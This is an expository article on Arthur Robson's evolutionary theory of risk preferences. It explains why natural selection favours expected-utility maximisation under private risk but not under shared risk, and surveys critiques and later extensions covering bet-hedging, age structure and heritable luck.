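# Robson's evolutionary basis for expected and non-expected utility

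## Why would natural selection produce expected-utility maximisers at all?

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics of rational choice under risk. A person who follows it attaches a number, a utility, to every possible outcome, and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. For a gamble that yields outcome x₁ with probability q₁, outcome x₂ with probability q₂ and so on, that value is

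q₁u(x₁) + q₂u(x₂) + …

where u(x) is the utility of x. Utility need not rise in step with money or food. For most people a tenth loaf of bread is worth less than the first, and someone like that will turn down some gambles even though they offer more bread on average.

In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, the economist Arthur Robson (1996) asked whether natural selection would produce individuals who maximise expected utility. He concluded that it would if each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's, but that if the whole population shares the same luck, selection favours a rule that violates expected utility theory.

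### Axioms and descent

Economists have mostly defended expected utility with axioms, conditions that any sensible preferences should meet. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, trace this method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1947 derived the formula for gambles with known probabilities, and to Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived it for cases where people must judge the probabilities themselves.

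Expected-utility theory relies heavily on the independence axiom, which says that if someone prefers A to B, mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion must not reverse the preference. Suppose Anna prefers fish to rice. One coin toss gives her fish on heads and soup on tails, and another gives her rice on heads and soup on tails. Under the axiom, she must not prefer the toss with rice. Soup is equally likely in both, so it should not affect her choice. A weighted average of utilities satisfies the axiom because the chance of soup adds the same amount to the value of each toss. Someone who breaks the axiom therefore cannot be maximising expected utility, whatever her utilities are.

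Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call the traditional approach, which takes preferences as given, "creationist". The theorist proposes axioms, judges whether they look plausible, and deduces how people who satisfy them will choose. Robson asks a causal question instead: if a population began with many different ways of choosing among gambles, which would outgrow the rest? The independence axiom then has to be derived or found false, and its appeal to economists is not evidence for it.

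### The result for a fixed environment

In the model, individuals reproduce asexually, live for one generation, and pass their rule for choosing among gambles to their children. Individuals who inherit the same rule form a type. Gambles pay out in resources such as food, and an offspring function, ψ, gives the expected number of offspring from a bundle of resources. The number is an expectation because two individuals with identical bundles can have different numbers of offspring. Every type has the same offspring function, so types differ only in the gambles they take.

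Risk is idiosyncratic when chance determines each individual's outcome separately, as when one forager finds a nest of eggs and another does not. It is aggregate when a single chance event, such as a drought, affects the whole population. In Robson's simpler case, the environment (the state of the world that all individuals share in a given generation) never varies, so all the remaining risk is idiosyncratic.

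Take a type whose members choose a gamble that yields bundle xₖ with probability qₖ. Averaging over the bundles, one member can expect

m = Σₖ qₖψ(xₖ)

offspring. Now suppose the type has N members, each with an independent draw. Some will do well and some will leave no children, but by the law of large numbers the total number of offspring divided by N gets ever closer to m as N grows. In a large population good and bad luck cancel out, and the type multiplies by very nearly m in each generation. After T generations N individuals have become about N × mᵀ.

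If a rival type's figure is m′, the ratio of this type's numbers to the rival's changes by a factor of (m/m′)ᵀ over T generations. When m is larger than m′, that factor grows without limit. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, makes the general point that a type whose growth factor always falls short of another's by at least some fixed proportion shrinks to nothing relative to it, whatever the starting numbers. The type with the largest Σₖ qₖψ(xₖ) therefore comes to dominate.

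That sum is the expected-utility formula with ψ in place of u. Ranking gambles by it satisfies the independence axiom because the sum is linear in the probabilities. The derivation doesn't depend on what individuals want, so an individual of the winning type need not think about children, as long as it ranks gambles in the order of their expected ψ.

The argument from the law of large numbers assumes a large population, but a new type presumably starts with a few individuals or just one. Robson's 1996 paper handles this with a branching process, a model of family trees in which each individual has a random number of children. Robson (2001) explains in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that the population may start small and may die out, but if the population as a whole survives, the type with the highest expected number of offspring comes to dominate.

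Survival needs separate treatment because a type with a higher average number of children can still die out while it is rare. Suppose members of one type have either no children or three, with equal chances, for an average of 1.5. Members of a second type have one child with probability 0.6 and two with probability 0.4, for an average of 1.4. The first type grows faster once it is numerous, but a line descended from a single founder of that type dies out with probability of about 0.62 (the solution of s = ½ + ½s³). The second type cannot die out, because every member has at least one child. With ten founders, the first type's probability of extinction falls below 1 per cent. The risk is therefore confined to the period when a type is rare, but a type that dies out then can return only through mutation.

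Levy, in *Evolution of Risk Aversion*, proposes the probability of having descendants forever as a rival to expected offspring as a measure of success. This measure implies risk aversion. If each child's line has an independent chance s of eventually dying out, n children leave at least one surviving line with probability 1 − sⁿ, so each further child adds less to that probability than the one before. The measure seems reasonable for a lone founder, but it hardly matters for a type with thousands of members, where expected offspring better predicts which type becomes common.

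### Risk in food and risk in offspring

Suppose resources are units of food and ψ(x) = √x, so that more food always means more offspring but with diminishing returns. Individuals can take 4 units for certain, or an even chance of 0 or 9 units. The gamble averages 4.5 units, so it offers more food. In offspring the comparison goes the other way:

- 4 units for certain give √4 = 2 offspring.
- The gamble gives ½ × √0 + ½ × √9 = 1.5 expected offspring.

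Suppose a population starts with equal and large numbers of a type that always takes the certain food and a type that always gambles. After ten generations without limits on growth, the cautious type has multiplied by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the gambling type by 1.5¹⁰, which is about 58. The cautious type is then about 18 times as numerous as the gambling type, and after twenty generations more than 300 times.

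The mixing test gives the result that the independence axiom requires. Suppose a coin toss replaces each option, giving the original option on heads and 1 unit of food on tails. Expected offspring fall to 1.5 for the safe option and 1.25 for the gamble, so the safe option still ranks higher.

Selection is neutral to risk in the number of offspring. Suppose one type always has exactly 2 offspring and another has an even chance of 0 or 4. Both average 2, so in a large population they grow at the same rate. If the 4 were raised to 5, the gambling type would grow faster. Aversion to risk in food comes entirely from the bend in ψ, because the first 4 units add two offspring while the next 5 add only one. The food gamble above is therefore worth only as much as 2.25 units for certain, half of what it yields on average.

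The attitude to risk changes if the curve relating food to offspring bends differently. If an animal needs at least 5 units of food to breed, then 4 units for certain are worthless, and only the type that gambles on 9 leaves descendants. The theorem therefore implies expected-utility maximisation but not risk aversion. The favoured type's attitude to risk depends on how food turns into offspring in its circumstances.

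### Two earlier derivations

Karni and Schmeidler derived expected utility from biology before Robson did, in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk* (1986). In their model, as Robson's survey describes it, an individual takes a gamble over wealth in each of several periods, dies if wealth falls to zero or below, and aims to maximise the probability of being alive at the end. That probability is the average of the chances of surviving onward from each level of wealth, weighted by the chance that the current gamble leads to that level. The chance of surviving onward from a level of wealth therefore serves as the utility of that level. It also depends on which gambles lie ahead, so this "utility" describes the individual's situation as much as its tastes. Survival is also only part of what selection acts on, since an animal that lives long but never breeds leaves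 no descendants.

In 1987, William Cooper worked instead with expected offspring, which Robson regards as the more fundamental criterion, and checked Savage's axioms one by one in a biological setting. Cooper later stated his theorem in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)* (2009): organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies, which rare alternatives cannot displace, conform to Savage's postulates. Robson observes in his survey that, once the set-up is in place, the conclusion is essentially a consequence of the law of large numbers. Cooper did allow for aggregate risk, but he assumed that some one type has the highest expected offspring in every environment, so aggregate risk cannot change which type grows fastest. Robson's 1996 paper drops this assumption and so arrives at non-expected utility.

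### Why carry a utility function?

The fixed-environment theorem concerns what individuals choose. An animal with a fixed response to every situation, and no internal utilities, could still take the gamble with the highest expected number of offspring. The theorem therefore leaves open why selection would produce animals that weigh outcomes against each other.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) answers by distinguishing what stays the same over time from what changes. A balanced diet affects fertility in much the same way from one generation to the next, so selection can build a taste for it into individuals. The odds of finding berries in a particular valley this week change far too quickly for selection to do the same, but the individual can observe them. Robson and Robalino compare this to a firm whose owner cannot follow the daily work and so gives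 the manager an incentive instead of detailed orders. In their foraging model, an animal divides its time among several foods and decides where to look for each. If the odds at every location held steady for long enough, selection could fix the whole timetable. If the odds are short-lived, an animal does best when it inherits a function from diet to reproductive success and is free to choose where to look.

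Robson's formal argument in 2001 uses a two-armed bandit, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown odds. Each try produces some rate of consumption, and each rate of consumption produces offspring at some rate. The individual alternates between the options, tracks how far one is ahead in total utility, and settles on the leader once the gap passes a preset threshold. This rule requires no beliefs about probabilities. Over a long series of tries, it achieves the evolutionary optimum whatever the unknown distributions are, provided that the utilities match the rates of offspring production. Robson also proved a converse, that any rule that is optimal for all distributions must produce choices as if it contained this utility function.

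Inherited utilities work better than learning directly from offspring because they in effect pool the experience of many ancestors, whereas one lifetime supplies too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino give an example in which option A yields 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1, while option B yields 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1. A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. An individual who tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin after a tie ends up with A only two times in three. After committing, this individual averages 14/9 offspring, compared with 15/9 for one born with a preference for A. This difference makes the type with the inborn preference about twice as numerous as the type that learns after ten generations.

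Robson's survey also argues that utilities require less storage than instructions for each choice. Encoding the right choice for every pair among 100 possible bundles would take 4,950 instructions, whereas 100 utilities and some fixed machinery for comparing them would produce the same choices.

### Vromen's objections

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), the philosopher of economics Jack Vromen argues that these scenarios are badly under-supported. He says Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors ever faced anything like a bandit problem or competed with automata whose every choice was inborn. If neither flexible choosers of this kind nor such automata existed, showing that the first would beat the second settles little.

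Vromen also argues that Robson assumes what he means to explain. The "simple" bandit rule requires a reliable tally kept over a long time, which demands a fair amount of cognition from creatures whose preferences are supposedly still forming. Vromen suggests a simpler rule: stay with an option if the last try was satisfying enough, and otherwise switch. An individual with the right utilities who follows this rule might keep switching forever, so the right utilities alone do not guarantee success. He questions the storage argument too, because he sees no reason why inborn behaviour should work by comparing bundles in pairs.

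Vromen puts forward an alternative to Robson's two candidates: a collection of specialised mechanisms, each of which handles one recurrent problem, such as finding a mate or avoiding predators, quickly and with little effort. He draws the idea from evolutionary psychology and from Gerd Gigerenzer's research group on heuristics. Such a collection can look flexible because different circumstances trigger different mechanisms, but it can fail badly in conditions unlike those in which it evolved. Vromen allows that Robson's conclusions may all turn out to be right.

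The worry about memory looks overdone, given an experiment that Robson's survey reports. John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor (1978) let great tits choose between two options with unknown probabilities of success. The birds gave up some immediate payoff to gather information, as a good solution requires, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. The experiment shows that a small bird can cope with the problem, though not that the birds followed Robson's rule. A forager with two feeding patches of unknown quality already faces something very like a bandit problem.

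Vromen's argument about the converse is stronger. Robson proved that an animal following an optimal rule must choose as if it had the utility function, but an automaton or a set of heuristics could also meet that condition, so the proof doesn't establish what goes on inside the animal. This weakens the account of why utility functions exist, but it doesn't affect the fixed-environment theorem, where only the choices matter. Heuristics that led their owners to the gamble with the highest expected number of offspring would spread exactly as fast as a utility function that did the same.

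The remaining disagreement is mostly an empirical one about ancestral life. The more often our ancestors faced new problems rather than the same few, the more selection would have favoured a general ability to compare options over specialised mechanisms. The contrast between the two may also be less sharp than either side makes it. Sinn treats instincts and preferences as points on a continuum, from rigid responses to ones that learning and reflection can modify.

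Recordings from monkeys' brains partly support Robson. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz (1999), whose work his survey also describes, recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys while signals announced one of two rewards. Many of the neurons responded more strongly to the signal for the reward the monkey preferred, roughly as we would expect if the brain stored utilities. But a middling reward produced a strong response when paired with a worse one and a weak response when paired with a better one. The monkeys' brains therefore seem to encode values on a scale that shifts with the options on offer, whereas ψ in Robson's theorem does not shift in that way.

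## What changes when a risk strikes everyone at once?

In a fixed environment, the type with the most expected offspring wins because good and bad luck cancel out among the members of each large type. A drought that halves every member's food does not cancel out this way. The type has a bad year however large it is, and only better years later can make up for it. Offspring add up within a generation but growth multiplies across generations, so averaging over time works differently from averaging over individuals.

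### The criterion for a random environment

Suppose environment s occurs with probability πₛ in each generation, independently of earlier generations. In that environment, each member of a type independently obtains bundle xₖ with probability qₖₛ. The type's long-run growth rate follows in three steps.

1. Within environment s the law of large numbers applies as before. A large type multiplies by its average number of offspring there, mₛ = Σₖ qₖₛψ(xₖ).
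2. Over T generations these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by T gives Σₛ (Tₛ/T) ln mₛ, where Tₛ is the number of generations spent in environment s.
3. As T grows, the fraction Tₛ/T approaches πₛ, by the law of large numbers again.

The long-run growth rate is therefore

Σₛ πₛ ln(Σₖ qₖₛψ(xₖ)).

Robson derived this criterion, which averages offspring within each environment, takes the logarithm of each average, and then averages the logarithms over environments. With only one environment, the logarithm doesn't change the ranking, so the criterion reduces to expected offspring. Sadowski and Sarver (2019) add in *Adaptive Preferences* that if a type with a finite population survives, its long-run growth rate is also given by this criterion. When that rate is positive, the type's risk of extinction approaches zero as its initial population increases.

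Suppose members of two types each have either 2 or 4 offspring, with equal probability. Each member of the first type tosses its own coin to settle the number. For the second type, in Robson and Robalino's image, a single giant coin settles it for everyone. The first type triples in every generation. The second doubles in about half of all generations and quadruples in the rest, so it typically grows by a factor of 8 over two generations, compared with 9 for the first type. The second type's growth factor per generation is therefore √8, or about 2.83, which is the geometric mean of 2 and 4. The first type's is 3, their arithmetic mean.

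The difference carries over to food. If x units of food yield ψ(x) = √x offspring, a gamble with equal chances of 4 or 16 units averages 10 units and yields 2 or 4 offspring. The gamble is worth 9 certain units if the risk is private, but only 8 if it is shared. The curvature of ψ lowers the value by one unit, and sharing the risk lowers it by another.

Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, approximates the effect of shared risk by subtracting from the mean the variance divided by twice the mean. Here that gives 3 − 1/6, again about 2.83. Private risk also lowers fitness slightly in a small population. According to Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, the biologist John Gillespie estimated this reduction as roughly the variance divided by the population size, which for these odds is 0.001 offspring in a population of 1,000.

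### Equal expected numbers

One could object that selection should favour neither type, because both have the same expected growth. The coin tosses in different generations are independent, so the expected size of the second type after T generations is 3ᵀ times its starting size, the same as for the first.

After two generations, the type with the shared coin has multiplied by 4, 8, 8 or 16, with equal probability. The average is 9, but the type is behind in three of the four histories. To be ahead after a long run, it needs heads in more than about 58.5 per cent of the tosses. The chance of that is 38 per cent after ten generations, 4.4 per cent after a hundred and less than one in ten million after a thousand. Its average keeps up with the other type's only because its lead becomes enormous in the increasingly rare histories where it is ahead.

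The logarithm of the ratio between the two types' populations, divided by the number of generations, approaches ln 3 − ln √8, which is about 0.059. Since this is positive, the ratio tends to infinity with probability one. The exceptions are sequences in which the share of heads never settles at one half, and these have probability zero. Sadowski and Sarver prove more generally that the ratio of the type with the higher long-run growth rate to the other type tends to infinity with probability one, whatever the starting numbers and even if the other type has the larger expected population.

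Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen gave a starker case in 1969, which Sober recounts. Each year a population multiplies by 1.1 with probability 0.9 and by 0.3 with probability 0.1. Its expected size grows by 2 per cent a year, reaching about 400 million times the starting size after a thousand years. Yet the geometric mean of the yearly multipliers is about 0.966, so the population is virtually certain to die out. Among a vast number of such populations, nearly all would disappear, and a few very large ones would account for the whole average.

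A real population goes through only one history. After many generations, the type with the highest long-run growth rate will very probably be in the majority. Expected population size is a correct average over all possible histories, but it includes very large populations from histories that didn't happen, so it doesn't predict the majority type.

The effect also appears within a single generation in the types' shares of the population. If each type starts at half, the type with the shared coin falls to 2/5 after tails, a loss of 10 percentage points, and rises to 4/7 after heads, a gain of only about 7. Extra offspring add less to a type's share when a good year has already made it numerous, so the shared-coin type's expected share falls even though its expected numbers match the other type's.

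### Choosing the dominated gamble

One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of outcome, and more likely to reach at least one level. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more to less will choose the dominating gamble. Robson notes in the abstract of his 1996 paper that selection in a random environment may favour the dominated gamble.

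If the shared gamble yields 2.1 or 4.1 offspring and the private gamble still yields 2 or 4, the shared gamble dominates. Each individual who takes it can expect 3.1 offspring instead of 3, and the type's expected population is larger in every future generation. But its growth factor is √(2.1 × 4.1), or about 2.93, so the type that takes the private gamble, with a growth factor of 3, still outgrows it. The type that takes the shared gamble would grow faster only if the bonus exceeded about 0.16 offspring in each outcome.

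Dominance compares gambles by what can happen to one individual, and by that standard the shared gamble is plainly better. But a type's growth rate also depends on what happens to its other members at the same time, which cannot be determined from one individual's odds. Robson and Robalino describe the resulting preferences as not purely selfish, even though the model includes no kindness and no benefit to the group beyond the number of copies of a type.

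### Breaking the independence axiom

Now suppose that years are rainy or clear with equal probability, and that individuals choose among three options.

| Option | Offspring in a rainy year | Offspring in a clear year | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| S | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

S beats R by 2.1 to 2, so the independence axiom requires a coin toss between S and C to be at least as good as a coin toss between R and C. Each individual tosses its own coin.

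- With R and C, half of the type takes each option every year. The average is 2.5 offspring in rainy and clear years alike, so the type multiplies by 2.5.
- With S and C, the average is 1.55 in a rainy year and 3.05 in a clear one, so the type multiplies by √(1.55 × 3.05), about 2.17.

The preference reverses because the value of C now depends on what it is combined with, whereas the chance of soup did not affect Anna's choice between fish and rice. R does well in exactly the years when C does badly, so it offsets C's swings. S offers the same every year and can only dilute them.

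The reversal depends on the coins being private. If one coin decided for the whole population, the toss between S and C would have a growth factor of about 2.05 and the toss between R and C a factor of 2, consistent with the axiom. When all risk is shared, the criterion is Σₛ πₛ ln ψ(xₛ), which is expected utility with ln ψ as the utility function. When all risk is private, the utility function is ψ. An observer who saw only one kind of gamble would therefore see no violation of expected utility. The theory fails when a single utility function has to cover both kinds, as it must once individuals choose between private and shared risks or use private coins to mix shared ones.

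### Why tossing a coin can pay

The toss between R and C also beats every option on the list. Its growth factor is 2.5, against 2.1 for S, the best pure choice. After ten generations, the randomising type is nearly six times as numerous as the type that always takes S. An expected-utility maximiser would never strictly prefer to randomise, because the expected utility of a coin toss is the average of the two options' utilities, which is never more than the higher one.

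An individual who tosses a coin between R and C has 4 offspring or 1 with equal probability, the same odds as one who always takes R. But the members of the randomising type no longer all succeed or fail together.

Robson retells a 1982 example from William Cooper and Robert Kaplan, in which animals face winters that are snowy or clear with equal probability. Animals that turn white in autumn do well in snow and badly without it, and those that stay dark do the opposite. In the extreme case, the wrong coat means certain death. An all-white type dies out in the first clear winter and an all-dark type in the first snowy one, while a type whose members each turn white with probability one half keeps half its members every winter. If every survivor leaves three young, the randomising type multiplies by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, over ten winters. The all-white type has the same expected growth, but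 it has one chance in 1,024 of multiplying by 59,049 and otherwise dies out.

For this to work, offspring must inherit the tendency to randomise rather than the parent's coat colour. If white parents had only white young and dark parents only dark, there would be two pure types, each vulnerable to a winter that didn't suit its coat. Stearns reports a related finding by Akira Sasaki and Stephen Ellner (1995), who compared single genotypes that produce several kinds of offspring with mixtures of genotypes that each produce one kind. The single genotypes could always invade the mixtures, because they vary less from one generation to the next.

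Half and half is right for the coats because the two kinds of winter are equally common and the stakes symmetrical. In Theodore Bergstrom's model of squirrels, also retold by Robson, they are neither. A squirrel that gathers enough nuts for a long winter survives the autumn with probability 1/2, since gathering is dangerous. One that gathers enough only for a short winter survives the autumn with probability 3/4, but starves if the winter is long. Long winters have a small probability α. If each squirrel stores for a long winter with probability h, the type's growth rate, leaving aside births, is

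α ln(h/2) + (1 − α) ln(h/2 + ¾(1 − h)).

If α is the probability of a long winter, the best share of squirrels to store for one, h, is 3α, as long as 3α is no more than 1. When one winter in a hundred is long, only 3 per cent of the squirrels should store for it. About 74 per cent of the type then survive an ordinary year and 1.5 per cent survive a long winter, so the geometric mean survival rate is about 0.71. If all the squirrels always stored for a long winter, the rate would be 0.5. Bergstrom's *Storage for Good Times and Bad* concludes that genetically identical animals are likely to differ at random in their attitudes to shared risk.

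The squirrel example also shows that the long run can take many generations. Squirrels that never prepare for a long winter have a slight edge in every ordinary year. There is a 37 per cent chance of a hundred ordinary winters in a row, after which their numbers relative to the randomising type would have grown by a factor of 2.7. Stearns warns that where disasters are this rare, a reckless type can stay ahead for hundreds or even thousands of generations. The criterion predicts which type wins eventually, but the losing type may be in the majority until the first long winter.

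Randomising can help even when no two options offset each other. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, consider a safe option of 2 offspring and a shared gamble on 1 or 5. If everyone plays safe, the growth factor is 2, and if everyone gambles, it is √5, or about 2.24. If two thirds gamble and one third play safe, the average number of offspring is 4 in good years and 4/3 in bad ones, which gives a growth factor of about 2.31.

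### What biologists already knew

Much of this was familiar in biology long before 1996. Heller and Nehama credit Lewontin and Cohen with showing that a population grows at the arithmetic mean of a gamble over offspring when each individual faces the risk separately, but at the geometric mean when everyone shares it. Stearns lists several earlier biologists whom others credit with the geometric mean, going back to Everett Dempster in 1955. The idea of spreading risk, which biologists call bet-hedging, was in print by 1966. *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) compares bet-hedging to the way investors spread their funds.

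The earliest use of the geometric mean that Stearns found was by Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Bernoulli imagined a merchant with goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea, on a route where 5 ships in 100 sink. He calculated that insurance at 800 rubles is worth buying only if the merchant's other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. This amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, and Bernoulli applied it to one merchant regardless of what happened to the others. Robson's logarithm would apply only to shared risks, such as a storm that sank the whole fleet, and not to the independent loss of one ship among many.

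Robson added the step from growth rates to preferences. Biologists had studied which trait spreads in a variable environment, and Robson asked how the winning type would rank gambles over food and other resources when private and shared risks occur together. He showed that no expected-utility function could reproduce that ranking. Heller and Nehama also credit him with the general rule that a population facing several shared gambles grows fastest if it divides itself among them in the way that maximises the expected logarithm of average offspring.

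Zhang, Brennan and Lo reached a similar result in *The origin of risk aversion* (2014), using a model in which individuals choose between two actions. They found that selection produces risk aversion when reproductive risk is shared ("systematic", as in finance) and risk neutrality when it is idiosyncratic. As in Robson's model, this neutrality applies to numbers of offspring, not to food.

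## Which assumptions carry the result, and do people behave as it predicts?

Robson's model makes six simplifying assumptions. Each child has one parent and inherits that parent's rule unchanged. Each type has many members. Each generation reproduces all at once and then dies. The environment in one generation is independent of earlier ones, the population can grow without limit, and each individual makes one choice in its life. Of these, the assumption of separate generations matters most to the result. Later papers have also identified two less obvious assumptions, that children do not inherit their parent's luck and that an individual's body does not adjust to the gamble it takes.

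### Assumptions that matter less

The result does not depend much on every generation facing the same choice. Because growth factors multiply, the best rule for one recurring decision is the same whatever the type does in other generations, as Sadowski and Sarver point out. Members of one generation may also face different decisions, since the model can treat the decision an individual meets as another matter of chance.

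The criterion also holds if good and bad years come in runs, as long as the share of each kind of year eventually settles, because only those shares enter the formula. But some runs may have been very long. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence from Wangjie Hu and colleagues (2023) that the population of modern humans' ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 a little less than a million years ago, and stayed there for about 100,000 years. A type with a few hundred members could easily have died out in that time, whatever its long-run growth rate.

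Unlimited growth is unrealistic. Robson and Robalino note that the human line's average growth factor over 1.8 million years must have been very close to 1. Crowding doesn't affect the argument if it removes the same proportion of every type, since halving two types leaves their ratio unchanged. It would matter if it removed a larger share of one type, such as a type that had most of its offspring in the same years as everyone else.

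The effect of sexual reproduction is harder to judge. A parent passes a given gene to each child with probability one half, which slows a rare gene's spread by the same factor whatever rule the gene produces. But a rule that depends on a combination of many genes might not pass down intact. Later models have mostly kept the assumption of a single parent.

### Births and deaths in continuous time

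Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, let births and deaths happen at any moment, at rates that do not depend on age, so a newborn can reproduce at once. In this setting, shared variation in the rates does no more harm than private variation.

Suppose a type's net birth rate is r₁ in one environment and r₂ in the other, and each environment prevails half the time. If T₁ of the first T years fall in the first environment, the type multiplies by

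e^(r₁T₁) × e^(r₂(T − T₁)).

The logarithm of this, divided by T, approaches (r₁ + r₂)/2. If the rates are private instead, half the members have each rate at any moment, so the type again grows at (r₁ + r₂)/2, and private and shared risk no longer produce different growth rates.

The shared coin gives a growth factor of 2 or 4 per generation. In continuous time these factors correspond to rates of ln 2 and ln 4, which average about 1.04 and give a factor of 2.83, the same as before. When luck is private, the factor is now also 2.83 instead of 3. A family growing at rate ln 4 quadruples in a generation only if its newborns reproduce at that rate too, but with private luck many of them draw the lower rate.

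Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, conclude that the two results do not conflict. A shared gamble between factors of 2 and 4 is the same as one between rates of ln 2 and ln 4. It is worse than a guaranteed factor of 3, the average of the factors, but equivalent to a guaranteed rate of 1.04, the average of the rates. The relevant comparison depends on whether, biologically, a private version of the risk would average out factors or rates.

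Shared and private risks again differ in their effects when disasters are sudden, because births have no time to compound. Robson and Robalino consider a catastrophe that strikes in one year out of a hundred and leaves only 3 per cent of the population alive. This adds about one percentage point to each individual's yearly risk of death. It would slow growth by about one point a year if the risk were private, but it slows growth by about 3.5 points when the risk is shared, since 0.01 × ln 0.03 is about −0.035.

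Robatto and Szentes therefore derive a utility with two parts. The part for varying birth and death rates is an ordinary expected utility, in which private and shared risks count equally. The part for disasters gives shared risks a lower value than equivalent private ones and does not have an expected-utility form.

### Waiting to reproduce

Few animals can breed at birth, and Robson and Samuelson show that a delay is enough to restore the contrast even without disasters. Their main tool is the Euler–Lotka equation, which gives a population's steady growth rate g from its births and deaths at each age:

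1 = ∫ e^(−ga) p(a) μ(a) da.

Here p(a) is the probability of surviving to age a, and μ(a) is the birth rate at that age. Suppose that females bear no daughters before age M and μ daughters a year from then on, with the same death rate d at all ages. Writing x for g + d, the equation becomes

x e^(xM) = μ.

If the delay M is zero, x equals μ, so growth rises in proportion to fertility, and alternating between good and bad spells does not lower average growth. With a delay, growth rises less than proportionally, because extra daughters don't give birth until they mature.

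Robson and Robalino use a rate of roughly 0.15 daughters a year for women in their prime among the Ache, a foraging people. At that average rate and with a delay of 15 years, growth before subtracting deaths averages about 5.5 per cent a year if everyone's fertility alternates between long spells at 0.05 and at 0.25. It averages 6.1 per cent if the variation between those rates is private. If all births come at a single age, the continuous model gives essentially the same results as Robson's original.

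Shared risk can also raise growth, however. For rare shifts in fertility, Robson and Samuelson find conditions under which shared risk lowers growth when it affects births at older ages but raises it when it affects births at young ages. Suppose that women bear daughters only at 15 and 45, averaging half a daughter at each age, and that nobody dies before 45. Long shared swings between 0.2 and 0.8 in the later births lower growth by about 0.3 per cent a year, while the same swings in the early births raise it by about 0.04 per cent. More births at 15 shorten the average generation, so each additional early birth adds more to growth, whereas more births at 45 lengthen it. Shared shifts in mortality rates, unlike sudden disasters, can raise growth whether they affect the young or the old.

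If food and other income mainly affect fertility, people should seek shared risks to income when young and avoid them as they age. Robson and Samuelson suggest that people would therefore move out of the stock market in later life. Robatto and Szentes have argued that shared risks remain neutral in a certain sense whatever the age structure, so the disagreement is partly about what to compare a shared risk with. Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2026) covers risk in age-structured populations in a separate chapter from the basic theory of risk.

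### Luck that runs in families

In all these models, a child's luck is independent of its parent's. But a forager who finds a good technique may pass it on to her children by example. In *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, Heller and Robson (2021) let a newborn inherit its parent's current birth rate, which the two share until one of them randomly draws a new one.

If draws give birth rate rₖ with probability qₖ, and each individual redraws at rate λ, then without deaths the type's growth rate x satisfies

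x = λ Σₖ qₖrₖ / (λ + x − rₖ).

In Heller and Robson's example, a draw gives a birth rate of 5 per cent a year with probability 0.1 and otherwise zero, for an average of 0.5 per cent. If individuals redraw once every 25 years on average, the redraw rate λ is 0.04 a year and the type grows by 2 per cent a year, four times the average draw. Parents with the high rate have more children, who start with the same rate, so 40 per cent of the population has the high rate at any time even though only one draw in ten produces it. Growth approaches 5 per cent a year as redraws become rarer.

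Selection can then favour a gamble with a low mean. This gamble's mean birth rate is 0.5 per cent, yet it beats a certain rate of 1 per cent. Heller and Robson conclude that the favoured type avoids most gambles over food, because fertility rises less than proportionally with food, but likes those that offer a small chance of a large prize. That fits the popularity of lottery tickets, although people may also buy them because they overestimate small chances.

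Inherited luck also violates the independence axiom, even when no risk is shared. By the formula above, a certain birth rate of 2.1 per cent beats the gamble's 2 per cent. Suppose that each draw begins with a private coin toss, and that tails gives a rate of zero instead of the original option. Growth under the certain option falls to about 1.3 per cent, but growth under the gamble falls only to 1.6 per cent, so the ranking reverses. Private risk therefore leads to expected utility only if luck is not inherited.

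Inheriting the parent's outcome helps here, unlike in the example of white and dark coats, because each family's luck changes separately. Heller and Robson call correlation between parent and child "vertical" and correlation within a generation "horizontal". They find that vertical correlation raises growth, while horizontal correlation tends to lower it.

### Bodies that prepare in advance

Sadowski and Sarver drop the assumption of a single offspring function. In their model, an individual also takes a hidden action, a choice or bodily adjustment that affects offspring but that someone observing the main choice does not see. For example, an animal might store fat before winter, or a family might choose a house to suit an uncertain income.

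Suppose an animal must prepare its body for either scarcity or plenty before it knows which is coming. Its expected offspring are as follows.

| | Certain scarcity | Certain plenty | Even chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body prepared for scarcity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Body prepared for plenty | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Best preparation | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If certain scarcity is worth 2 and certain plenty 4, expected utility requires an even chance of each to be worth 3, but it is worth only 2 because no single body suits both outcomes. The independence axiom fails too. Scarcity and the even chance are both worth 2, so the axiom requires them to remain equal when each is mixed with plenty by a coin toss. But the toss between scarcity and plenty is worth 2, while the toss between the even chance and plenty is worth 3. If scarcity carried a small bonus, it would be better than the even chance on its own but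 worse once each was mixed with plenty.

All of this risk is private. The violation arises because the animal's body has to prepare before the outcome is known. If it could prepare afterward, the even chance would be worth 3 again. An observer who recorded the preparation as well as the gamble would also see no violation, since the animal chooses the combination with the most expected offspring.

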